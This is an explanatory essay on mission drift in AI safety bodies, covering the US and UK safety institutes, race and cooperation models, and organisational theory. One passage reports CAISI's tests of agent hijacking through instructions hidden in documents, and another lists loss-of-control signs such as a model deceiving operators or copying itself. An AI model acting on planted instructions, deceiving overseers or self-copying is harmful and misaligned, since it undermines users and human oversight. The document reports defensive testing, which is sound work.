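# Mission drift in institutions founded to coordinate AI safety

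## Which institutions were founded to coordinate AI safety, and what were they meant to do?

In November 2023, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a new office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, to lead the government's work on "AI safety and trust", above all by evaluating the most advanced AI models (*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). The office's old web address now leads to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The center still evaluates models, and NIST also tasks it with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's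 term for AI, under an executive order described in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026), a report on NASA's rush to comply.

The US institute is among the bodies that companies and governments have set up since 2015, most of them since 2023, to make advanced AI safe and to keep developers and states working together on it. Mission drift is a lasting shift in an organisation's actual work and priorities away from its founding purpose. Rechartering is a formal change to an organisation's name, mandate or legal form by somebody with the authority to make it. Rechartering need not immediately change what staff do, and an institute can drift for years under its original name. Capture occurs when a public body serves the companies or people whose conduct it exists to check. Drift can result from funders' wishes or a change of government, among many other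 causes, and it can show in budgets, appointments and daily tasks as well as in names.

### Why one careful developer is not enough

Careful development takes time and money. A company that spends three extra months testing a model gives its rivals three months to gain ground, and a government that restrains its own companies risks letting those in other countries get ahead. Before slowing down, each would like some assurance that the others will too.

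*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The enmity e measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

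Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, it raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the cut adds a risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk, even though no team wants a disaster. If the enmity is halved to e = 0.5, two teams take full precautions.

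The model also shows that more information can increase the risk. If the two teams at full enmity learn both teams' capabilities, the risk rises from one half to two thirds, because a leader who sees a close rival behind cuts precautions to stay in front. This result concerns information about capability, and Armstrong and colleagues still recommend building trust, sharing technologies and merging projects, all of which lower enmity. They add that agreements could let teams leave the dangerous equilibrium.

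What a team needs to know before it enters such an agreement is whether the others will keep it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked this out when all three were at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. Let p be the probability, in one company's eyes, that its rival will develop responsibly. Responsible development is then the better choice for the company if

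p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

Here a is a company's payoff when both companies are careful, b when only it is careful, c when only it cuts corners, and d when both cut corners. Raising p, a or b, or lowering c or d, makes cooperation more likely.

Suppose a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 2. Being careful is then the better choice once p exceeds two thirds, so a trustworthy report that the rival is being careful can change what the company does. If c is 5 instead, being careful is never the better choice, however sure the company is of its rival, because cheating a careful rival yields more than joining it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and assurance alone does not solve it. Either the payoffs have to change, for instance through fines or liability, or the companies have to deal with each other repeatedly, so that a company that cheats loses the other's future cooperation.

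It is unsettled which case fits AI. Axios takes a side in its headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, seems at first to support the other side in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too, as a company with the first set of payoffs would. But the essay also gives reasons for doubt. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that carried on in secret could inherit the lead. A promise to stop if others stop is also easy to make while nobody can check whether they have. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues more generally that even a willing company cannot credibly promise to keep up its safety standards without outside enforcement.

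In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi), describes companies and countries as under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown, since those tools do not yet exist.

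The whole argument depends on the premise that being first to market is an advantage, which may not hold. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers often do better than pioneers, and where that is true, the pressure to skimp on safety is weaker. They also ask why drug companies, which gain from speed too, do not race to the bottom on safety. They answer that regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe drugs expensive for the firms that sell them. AI developers faced little pressure of this kind in 2019.

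### What a shared tester or forum can add

If the same outside body tests every company's models, each company learns something about its rivals' precautions without having to take their word for it. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) adds that competition law and concerns about intellectual property limit what companies can tell one another, so a trusted intermediary could pass the information on. *Coordinated Pausing* goes further and proposes that developers coordinate pauses based on the results of model evaluations. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that AI labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

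The founding documents, and writing about them, often refer to frontier models and pre-deployment testing. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. In pre-deployment testing, the developer gives an outside body early access to such a model, and the testers try to find out what it can do and how well its safeguards hold before it is released.

The UK institute's planned tests show what this means in practice. Its staff would look at four things:

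- whether a model could help somebody carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon;
- its effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and harm to democracy;
- how easily an attacker could break its safeguards;
- signs that people might lose control of it, such as an ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

This covers precautions as well as capabilities, which matters in light of the race model, where knowledge of capabilities alone made things worse.

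### The three families

Government safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The first was Britain's, which grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, announced by the government in April 2023 and given £100 million. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the institute on 26 October 2023, and the government published its functions and scope on 2 November (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). Its mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its three functions were to evaluate models, do basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Ministers promised that developers would no longer be "marking their own homework" (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*).

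The institute had little power to keep that promise. It was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and had no say over releases. Companies had pledged to give the Taskforce priority access to their models, and the government hoped they would extend the pledge to the institute. In the inequality above, the institute could raise p but had little direct control over the payoffs.

Its American counterpart, announced the same week, was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and focused more on standards. It was meant to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content, to give researchers places to run tests, and to align its work with that of similar institutes in allied countries. A consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups followed in February 2024 and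 was placed under the institute, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*.

The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where governments and developers agreed to collaborate on testing. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments issued a statement of intent on the science of AI safety. The institutes then formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to its founding statement (2024), members planned to share research, work towards common testing practices, agree on how to interpret test results and include countries at every level of development. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China was not a founding member, so any assurance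 the Network could give was limited to states that were mostly on good terms already.

The third family consists of safety teams inside the companies and legal structures that tie a company to a purpose other than profit. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Its 2018 charter, which Askell and colleagues quote, addresses the race problem with a promise to stop competing and start helping if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI is roughly AI that can do most of what people can. The charter's promise leaves open who would judge that a rival had met those conditions. Anthropic instead chose to be a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit but need not put that benefit first.

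| Institution | Founded | Founding purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Government institutes** | | |
| UK AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Minimise surprise from advances in AI; test models, do research, share information |
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Lead federal work on AI safety and trust; develop standards and tests |
| **International forums** | | |
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | November 2023 | Start international work on finding and reducing the risks of advanced AI |
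| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | November 2024 | Bring members' research, testing and guidance into line |
| **Companies** | | |
| DeepMind (part of Google since 2014) | 2010 | Build general AI and apply it to society's problems |
| OpenAI | December 2015 | Develop AI for the benefit of humanity, as a nonprofit |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit |
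| OpenAI's Superalignment team | July 2023 | Find ways, within four years, to control AI much more capable than people |

### More than one aim from the start

Hardly any of these bodies had safety as its only aim. The companies existed to build the technology whose dangers they warned about. The UK government wanted its institute to make Britain a "global hub" for safety research, increase the country's stake in a strategic technology, and make AI safer so that it could be adopted more widely. National security was another aim. The institute's scope covered both safety and security, and it would draw on the expertise of the defence and security services. The government partly separated these aims. When the Taskforce became the institute, the ministry kept the work of finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's AI industry.

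Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo presented the US institute as a way to manage the risks of AI and "harness the benefits". The president wanted the country to lead in AI that was both safe and innovative. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (May 2024), Raimondo argued that safety fosters innovation. On that view the two aims do not compete, so nobody had to specify which should take priority if they did.

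Drift should therefore be judged against what the founders wrote. Either institute would be drifting if it permanently abandoned a task its founders had named, such as the UK institute's tests for bias and manipulation or the US institute's work with allied institutes. It is not drift when the US institute helps American industry, or if the UK institute lets a risky model go to market, because the UK institute never had the power to stop one.

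The founding texts have weaknesses as a standard for measuring drift. The American text is a press release, and the British one is a non-binding policy paper, though ministers laid it before Parliament. Both are broad. The UK government defined AI safety as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, including physical, psychological, social and economic harms, and it reserved the right to adjust the institute's activities within the headline mission. An institute could drop much of its early work and still fit such broad wording, so a comparison has to look at specific tasks. Britain also promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided that the institute could show it still needed that much.

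## Why do organisations drift, and how can drift be told from adaptation?

Scholars of organisations have studied older cases that can be compared with the AI safety bodies, including a socialist party, a regional development agency and a polio charity. They have drawn quite different explanations from these cases.

### Leaders who protect the organisation, and rules that become ends

In *Political Parties* (1911), Michels wrote about the German Social Democrats, the first socialist party with a million members. He had been active in the party from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024).

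Michels argued that ten thousand members cannot meet in one hall and debate, so they elect delegates. In the party's early days, a delegate kept an ordinary job and received little or no pay for party work. As the work became more technical, the party needed people who knew the law and could run an office, so it began to pay them and, from 1906, to train them at a school in Berlin. Michels counted 141 students for 1910–11: 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 got a job in it as soon as they finished, and 40 had to go back to manual labour. An official who might have to return to manual labour has a lot to lose if the state breaks up the party or the members choose somebody else. In some places the leaders nominated one another in turn as delegates to the party congress. Michels concluded that paid leaders become almost impossible to remove, and that even the most revolutionary party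 ends up conservative. The encyclopedia entry *Oligarchy, Iron Law of* says that the party had become an end in itself for its elite, rather than a means to revolution.

Michels thought that this happens in every organisation, which is almost certainly too strong. In the encyclopedia article *Voluntary Associations*, the sociologist David Sills collects several replies. Reinhard Bendix pointed out that a ruling clique can impose its own idea of success only while the members disagree about what success is. Seymour Martin Lipset studied a trade union that stayed democratic, though he thought most unions could not. *Avoiding bureaucratization and mission drift in associations*, by Rothschild, Chen and colleagues, reviews research on many nonprofits, especially local ones, that have avoided both oligarchy and bureaucracy, for instance by giving all members a say. A government safety institute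 has no members, so it cannot use that method. Michels's point about careers still applies to it, because directors and staff whose jobs depend on the institute's survival have a reason to accept a new mission if the alternative is closure.

Robert Merton identified a cause of drift that does not require self-interest. In a 1940 essay, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), he argued that a bureaucracy works only if its officials behave reliably, so it trains them to be devoted to the rules and rewards them with steady promotion and a pension. Officials tend to become more devoted than the job requires, valuing the rules for their own sake and applying them even to cases no one foresaw when writing them. When people come to pursue a means, such as funding, access or procedure, as an end, sociologists call it goal displacement.

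Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau held that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he sailed on an American-flagged ship as a member of an American expedition. The bureau explained that counting the expedition's base as American soil would intrude on international questions.

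In Balchen's case the officials went wrong by carrying on as before. A safety institute would make the same mistake if it kept running a test because its procedures required it, even though the test no longer distinguished strong models from weak ones. So an unchanged list of tasks does not prove that an institution has kept to its purpose.

### Outsiders who hold something the organisation needs

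Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) examines the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that Congress created in 1933 to develop a poor region with dams and cheap electricity. The agency delegated parts of its agricultural programme to local organisations. This drew them into its policy-making and, as Sills summarises the book, deflected the agency from some of its major goals. Selznick called this co-optation. An agency that co-opts outsiders gives them a share in its decisions, usually to gain their support or knowledge, and they can use that share to steer it. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) credits the book with inspiring later scholars to study organisations as places where interest groups struggle for control.

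The US AI Safety Institute's consortium faces a similar risk. The size of the risk depends on what the members do, because a partner that carries out part of a programme has far more influence over it than one that submits comments.

Outsiders can influence an organisation without a formal say in its decisions. Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, argued that organisations adjust to suit whoever controls the resources they need to survive, and offered two cases. In the first, Israeli managers stated how much profit they would give up to invest in a development area created by the government. The larger the government's share of a firm's sales, the more profit its manager was willing to give up. The second looked at American defence contractors and the laws on hiring women. Contractors that depended more on government business were more likely to reply positively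 to women who asked for work.

Both findings are correlations, and the Israeli one concerns what managers said they would do. They fit the theory, and they show that dependence can move an organisation in a direction many people would welcome, since these firms moved towards public aims. The direction depends on who the patron is and what the patron wants. The UK institute started with two patrons, because it needed money from the government and models from the developers. More money could not make up for a company's refusal to hand over its model, so even a well-funded institute had a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tested.

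*The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) examines organisations that pursue a social mission by selling things. These hybrids have to account for both social and financial performance, and they answer to more than one group, such as investors and the people they are meant to help. Customers and investors can usually tell quickly when the financial side is failing. There may be nobody with comparable information or power on the social side, so a board can neglect it for a long time without hearing a complaint.

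Ebrahim and colleagues separate hybrids into two types. As Wolf and Mair (2019) explain, a differentiated hybrid runs one activity for profit and another for its mission, while an integrated hybrid pursues both through a single activity. A shop that funds a shelter is differentiated, and if its board moves money from the shelter to the shop, the transfer will appear in the accounts. In an integrated hybrid, a shift towards profit may not appear there, because every dollar pays for both aims. An AI company that says it makes AI safer by building and selling it is close to the integrated type, so outsiders have to look at how it does the work, such as how long it tests a model before release. They can also look at how it describes its aims. Ebrahim read the removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement as a sign that profit now came first.

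### The charity that succeeded

Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. It paid for research while volunteers across the United States collected money and helped patients. On 12 April 1955 its head, Basil O'Connor, announced the success of the Salk vaccine, and people asked what the foundation would do next. According to an oral history at Columbia University, O'Connor replied that it was considering mental health, which he called the country's greatest single problem. It eventually chose arthritis and birth defects. According to March of Dimes' own history, the foundation changed its name to the March of Dimes in 1979. VCU Libraries say it now works on the health of mothers and children.

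Sills studied the foundation shortly before it achieved its goal, for his 1957 book *The Volunteers*. He predicted that it would survive the loss of its cause because its volunteers had already made it something broader than a polio charity. A decade later, in *Voluntary Associations*, he reported that it was still thriving. He treats this as a case of "goal succession", an idea he takes from Peter Blau's study of two government agencies. Blau saw officials there adopt new goals once they had reached the old ones, partly because an organisation has to give its members something to work for and justify its own existence.

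Michels's explanation also fits the polio foundation, which had offices, donors and a famous name, and found a new use for them. Its motives may have been no purer than those of the German party officials. The difference is that the foundation turned to other work because there was much less left to do for polio patients, not because it lost interest or a donor objected.

Most organisations never get that far. Sills describes several groups whose goals became irrelevant or out of reach because circumstances changed. The Townsend Organization campaigned in the 1930s for a national pension that would also lift the economy out of the Depression. When the Depression ended and private pensions spread, it turned to recreation for the elderly and kept itself going by selling goods, while its membership collapsed. The YMCA, which initially focused on the spiritual, mental and social condition of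 young men, fared better. As society became more secular, it put more weight on sport and social life, and admitted women, boys and non-Protestants. Whether it adapted or drifted depends on how much of its original purpose was religious, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

Adaptation is a change in the work that keeps serving the founding purpose under new conditions, while succession is a change of purpose after the old one has been achieved or has become pointless. An AI safety institute cannot claim succession until somebody has made advanced AI safe. It can claim adaptation, and a good check on that claim is to ask what changed first. If a new kind of cyberattack appeared and the institute moved staff to test for it, the danger explains the move. If only the minister or the main investor changed, the claim is much weaker. Often the danger and the minister or investor will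 have changed within the same few months, and then the timing does not help to tell adaptation from drift.

### A test on 379 lenders

These are all single cases, chosen because something interesting happened in them. Research on microfinance comes closer to a proper test. Microfinance lenders exist to make very small loans to very poor people, and critics have long suspected that they move on to better-off customers as they become more commercial. *Microfinance mission drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) checked this on 379 lenders in 74 countries, using data from 1998 to 2008 that outside rating agencies collected.

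Mersland and Strøm mainly measured average loan size, which is the total value of a lender's loans divided by its number of borrowers, adjusted for local prices. If a lender moves away from poor borrowers, its average loan should grow. Across the industry, the average loan was 2.2% smaller in 2007 than in 1999, even though income per head in developing countries nearly doubled between 1998 and 2008. Group loans, which the poorest can get without collateral, became slightly more common, and so did lending in rural areas. But the share of lenders with a policy of favouring women fell by 35% between 2001 and 2007. Mersland and Strøm still conclude that there was no drift overall.

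They also explain how a lender could drift without anybody deciding that it should. Leaving out deposits and risk, their model comes down to this:

average loan = (profit per borrower + cost per borrower) ÷ interest margin

Suppose a lender earns a 20% margin on its loans, spends $60 a year on each borrower and needs a profit of $10 from each. Its average loan then has to be $350. If the owners want $30 of profit instead, the average has to rise to $450, and the poorest borrowers drop out. But if the staff cut the cost to $40 and the owners still want $10, an average of $250 is enough. The data show a similar pattern. A rise of one standard deviation in cost per borrower went with a rise of 0.85 standard deviations in the average loan, compared with 0.54 for profit per borrower. The link with cost also held in all three main statistical models, while the link with profit held in only two.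 So a mission that is expensive to carry out is vulnerable to drift, even when everybody involved still believes in it.

The result has limits. A larger average loan can mean that old borrowers have done well and now borrow more, which would be a success. Most of the lenders had sought a rating to attract outside funding, so they may not be typical. And an average for the whole industry can hide drift in part of it. *Mission Drift in Microfinance* (2009), which covers 600 lenders in 84 countries, reports signs of drift among those that were commercialising rapidly, whose average loan grew as their mix of clients changed. The two studies are compatible, since Mersland and Strøm also find larger loans where profits are higher. Similarly, a verdict on AI safety institutes as a group could easily be wrong about any one of them.

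### Six signs of drift

Judged by loan size alone, the lenders appear faithful to their mission, but their policy on women, taken alone, suggests drift, so it is safer to compare several things over time. The baseline is still the declared mission, which is also the starting point of Armendáriz and Szafarz's work on microfinance. Six comparisons are useful for AI safety bodies.

| Sign | Evidence of drift | Evidence against drift |
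|---|---|---|
| **Written mandate:** the law, charter or policy paper that sets the aims | A founding task disappears from the text and no other body takes it on | The wording changes but every founding task is still there |
| **Tasks and outputs:** the tests, research and guidance that staff produce | Staff drop a founding task, or do it only where it also serves a newer aim | Staff do the same work under a new label, or swap an outdated test for a better one |
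| **Money and staff:** what the founding work gets | Its part of the budget shrinks, and nobody replaces its specialists when they leave | Spending keeps up with the amount of work, and new recruits have the skills it needs |
| **Reporting line and appointments:** whom the head answers to, and why that person got the job | The head now answers to an official whose job is to promote the industry, or got the post through loyalty to a patron | The head has relevant expertise and can still report bad news to people who will act on it |
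| **Partners and access:** who works with the body and what they let it see | Safety researchers and foreign institutes lose contact, while the companies under test gain a say over the tests | Companies still give early access after an unwelcome result, and outside researchers stay involved |
| **Conduct in a conflict:** what leaders do when the mission hurts a patron's interest | They delay, soften or bury a finding | They publish it or act on it and accept the cost |

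The written mandate is the easiest of these to check but probably the least informative, because a minister can rewrite it quickly while the staff carry on as before. Conduct in a conflict is the most informative, but it is also the rarest evidence, and often only insiders see it. An institute that has never produced an unwelcome finding has not shown that it would publish one. The models it tested may have been fine, or its staff may not have looked very hard for problems.

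The six are not independent either. If a government halves an institute's budget, staff will leave and publications will fall, and a careless observer could count one decision as three pieces of evidence. Secrecy can also mislead. An institute that moves into national security work may publish less while testing as much as ever, so an observer who sees fewer publications should look for other evidence of testing, such as job advertisements or a developer's own account of who tested its model.

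A change also has to last to count as drift. A new director may drop a programme and restart it a year later. A change that survives the next budget and the next director is much stronger evidence of drift.

### When a budget doubles

Money looks like the most objective of the six signs, but the same budget figures can support opposite verdicts. For example, a hypothetical institute founded to test models for dangerous capabilities spends half of its annual budget of 50 million on that testing. A few years later, the budget is 100 million and the share for testing has fallen to 30%, although the amount spent on it has risen from 25 million to 30 million.

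| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | 50 million | 100 million |
| Share spent on the founding purpose | 50% | 30% |
| Amount spent on the founding purpose | 25 million | 30 million |
| Amount spent on everything else | 25 million | 70 million |

The institute's critics will point out that testing got only a small share of the new money, 5 million of the extra 50 million, and argue that whoever allocated it cared mostly about other things. The director will answer that the amount spent on testing has risen by a fifth, and that an institute can't be abandoning work it spends more on than ever.

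Both are right, because the share is evidence about priorities and the amount about work done. The share also gives some idea of what would happen in a bad year. If the budget fell back to 50 million and the new proportions stayed, testing would get 15 million, well below its original amount. The amount matters more to somebody who only wants to know whether this year's models will get a proper test.

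The amount spent on testing also has to be adjusted for prices and workload. If salaries and computing costs have risen by more than 20%, 30 million now buys less testing than 25 million did before. The workload may have grown too. If the institute used to test five models a year and now has to test ten, spending per model has fallen from 5 million to 3 million. If prices and workload have stayed flat, it is fair to conclude that the institute's priorities have shifted but its founding work has survived, which is mild drift and worth watching. If prices have risen that much or the number of models has doubled, the director's defence mostly fails.

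An institute can also stay committed to its purpose while losing much of its capacity to pursue it. If its budget falls from 50 million to 20 million and the share spent on testing rises from 50% to 80%, spending on testing falls from 25 million to 16 million. The institute is underfunded, which is a different problem from drift and calls for a different response.

### Who may change a public body's aims?

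So far this section has measured drift against the founders' purpose, which is open to objection. Ministers set up the UK institute, and voters can replace ministers. If a new government thinks that the old one worried about the wrong things, it is hard to see why a policy paper from 2023 should bind it. In Merton's account of how a bureaucracy is supposed to work, voters elect the people at the top to influence an organisation's purposes, and permanent staff carry those purposes out. He adds that staff who dislike a new official may withhold information, or send over so many documents that the official cannot even sign them all. Employees who cling to a founding mission against an elected government's orders may look like heroes to people who share the mission, but they look rather like Michels's party officials to everybody else.

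The objection is a good one, but it concerns whether the change was wrong, and the six signs are meant to show only whether an institution drifted. Drift is a matter of fact, and two people who vote for opposing parties should be able to agree on it from the same documents and budgets. Whether the change was wrong depends on who had the authority to make it and how it affected people. Michels made a similar distinction, holding that science need not ask whether leadership is good or evil. Sills notes that critics of the idea of goal displacement have also argued that the new goals may be better than the old ones.

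So an institute can drift for good reasons. A government might order its testers to drop their work on bias and move everyone to biological weapons risks. If the order lasts, the institute has drifted from one of its founding tasks, but the government was entitled to give the order and may have been right about which danger was greater. In Balchen's case, by contrast, the bureau stuck to its rules and treated him absurdly.

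A reasonable rule for democratic authority over an institute's aims is that whoever set an aim can change it by the same route. A minister can withdraw a predecessor's policy paper, but only parliament should change an aim it has written into law. The change should also be public, because voters cannot judge a change that nobody has announced. A rechartering records who made the decision and when, whereas an institute that quietly stops doing part of its job leaves nobody to hold responsible. Even then, an election may give little consent to the change, as few people choose a government for its views on model testing. If a government changes the mandate because the companies under test asked for it, the change may be lawful and still be capture.

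Companies cannot justify a change of purpose by appealing to elections. A board that changes a charity's purpose to please investors has no mandate from voters, and donors may have given money for the old purpose.

Even a proper change of mission can leave others worse off. If a developer held back because it trusted an institute's tests of its rivals, it has to reconsider once the tests stop, even if a minister had good reasons for stopping them.

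## How did the US AI Safety Institute become a centre for standards and competition?

The Trump administration has renamed the US institute twice, in June 2025 and in autumn 2026. It made both changes openly and with the authority to do so. It is harder to judge whether the institute has also drifted, because it now has testing agreements with more companies than it had under its original name.

### From one president's order to the next

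In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave the Commerce Department a list of tasks. Such an order directs federal agencies, and the next president can revoke it without a vote in Congress. The department created the institute that November to support its part of the order, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). The institute began without a basis in law, though members of Congress have since proposed bills to give it one.

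In May 2024, the Commerce Department released a strategy for the institute. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Strategic Vision for Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (AISI)* summarises its three goals as advancing the science of AI safety, demonstrating safe practices and supporting global coordination. The strategy covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the institute's first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, followed in August. In November, the Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network in San Francisco. Around the same time, the American and British institutes tested a model together before its release.

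In January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Biden's order, which the institute had been helping to carry out, but this did not close the office. A new order of 23 January (reproduced by CustomsMobile) made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump later described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

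Over the next few months, the institute narrowly escaped large cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, and had no place at an AI summit in Paris, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. The article appeared shortly before the renaming and attributed the name in its headline to two sources familiar with the plan. One of them had seen a draft press release that left the institute with largely the same responsibilities, including international work. So the administration was still considering a name with "safety" in it late in the process.

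On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a new name for the institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The promise is odd because NIST is not a regulator and the institute never had the power to limit anybody. In the next sentence, Lutnick promised to keep AI systems secure by "our national security standards". In an opinion piece the following day, Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory".

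### The old and new mandates

Lutnick's statement gave the institute six tasks, and the mandate that NIST now publishes repeats them almost word for word. NIST has changed "AI" to "SI", for "super intelligence", and no longer names its Information Technology Laboratory as the institute's partner on standards. The main change to the mandate therefore came in June 2025, and the second renaming changed very little.

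| Subject | Founding texts, 2023–24 | Mandate since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Risks** | Risks to national security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
| **Guidelines and standards** | Standards for the safety, security and testing of models, and for authenticating AI-generated content | Guidelines to measure and improve security; help for industry with voluntary standards |
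| **Developers** | Test advanced models to find new risks | Make voluntary agreements, lead unclassified tests and act as industry's main contact in government |
| **Foreign models** | No separate task | Assess "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition; look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" |
| **Federal agencies** | Lead the government's work on AI safety and trust | Develop and run tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies |
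| **Other countries** | Work with allied institutes and support global coordination on AI safety | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology; ensure US dominance of standards |

The word "demonstrable" could exclude many risks. Testers can show that a model writes working attack code, but they would find it much harder to show in advance that people will lose control of a future model, or that chatbots will slowly damage public debate. But the list of risks begins with "such as", so a director who wanted to test models for deception could probably still do so.

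The text no longer mentions individual rights or the authentication of AI-generated content. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, had made watermarks for such content a focus in March 2024. Part of that work has moved to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. Slides from March 2026 describe how the laboratory evaluates deepfakes and is building a benchmark for forensic examiners who have to detect them (NIST, 2026). The laboratory also runs a programme on the positive and negative effects of AI in use, as it did before the renaming.

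Individual rights have fared worse. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025, calls on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk management framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. In March 2026, NIST still listed the revised framework as future work.

Two of the six tasks concern foreign systems. A government has good reason to check a foreign model for backdoors before its departments use it, and that is safety work by most definitions. Tracking who is ahead is different because it doesn't show whether anyone's model is safe.

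The clause on other countries comes closest to a reversal. The founders wanted the institute to align its work with that of US allies, but under its present mandate it must resist allied governments' rules when they burden American companies. The staff can do both, and they still work with the British institute. But foreign officials who discuss test results with them now have to consider that the staff may also be collecting arguments against their countries' laws.

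### What the staff worked on

NIST showed the March 2026 slides to its advisory committee. They give CAISI five focus areas:

- support the spread and adoption of AI throughout the US economy;
- shape the international environment to support the adoption of American AI;
- track strategic competition between the US and China;
- support the secure deployment of American AI;
- protect American AI from adversaries.

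In earlier slides, NIST gave the institute the goals of advancing the science of AI safety and developing tests and guidelines to "accelerate the safe development of AI" in the US and around the world. The interest in faster progress is therefore not new, but the word "safe" has been dropped and the rest of the world is now treated as a market for American products.

CAISI's tests have changed much less than its list of priorities. It measured models' general abilities in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, and worked with other agencies to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. It also tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as reading and answering email. An attacker can "hijack" an agent by hiding instructions in a document it reads. To study this, the staff built a copy of an office software suite, filled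 it with thousands of realistic files and tried to hijack agents using it. They also wrote a program that improves its attacks by trial and selection, because fixed tests often make a model look safer than it is.

NIST's slides credit CAISI with a January 2025 blog post on agent hijacking, published when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The agent-testing programme evidently continued through the renaming.

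Other work in the slides would have looked out of place in 2024. CAISI was preparing guidelines against "distillation", in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's. The guidelines would help American companies protect their lead. NIST and the White House science office were also holding roundtables on what stops hospitals, schools and financial firms from adopting AI, and planned for CAISI to run evaluation projects to lower those barriers.

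### Twenty-one publications

NIST lists 21 news items and publications for the institute, which allow a rough comparison of the periods before and after June 2025. Most are undated, but their order and wording suggest that 5 are from the earlier period and 16 from the later one.

| Kind of output | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of Chinese models | 0 | 4 |
| Guidance, standards and research on measurement | 2 | 8 |
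| Agreements and joint work with companies, agencies or other institutes | 2 | 4 |
| Other | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **5** | **16** |

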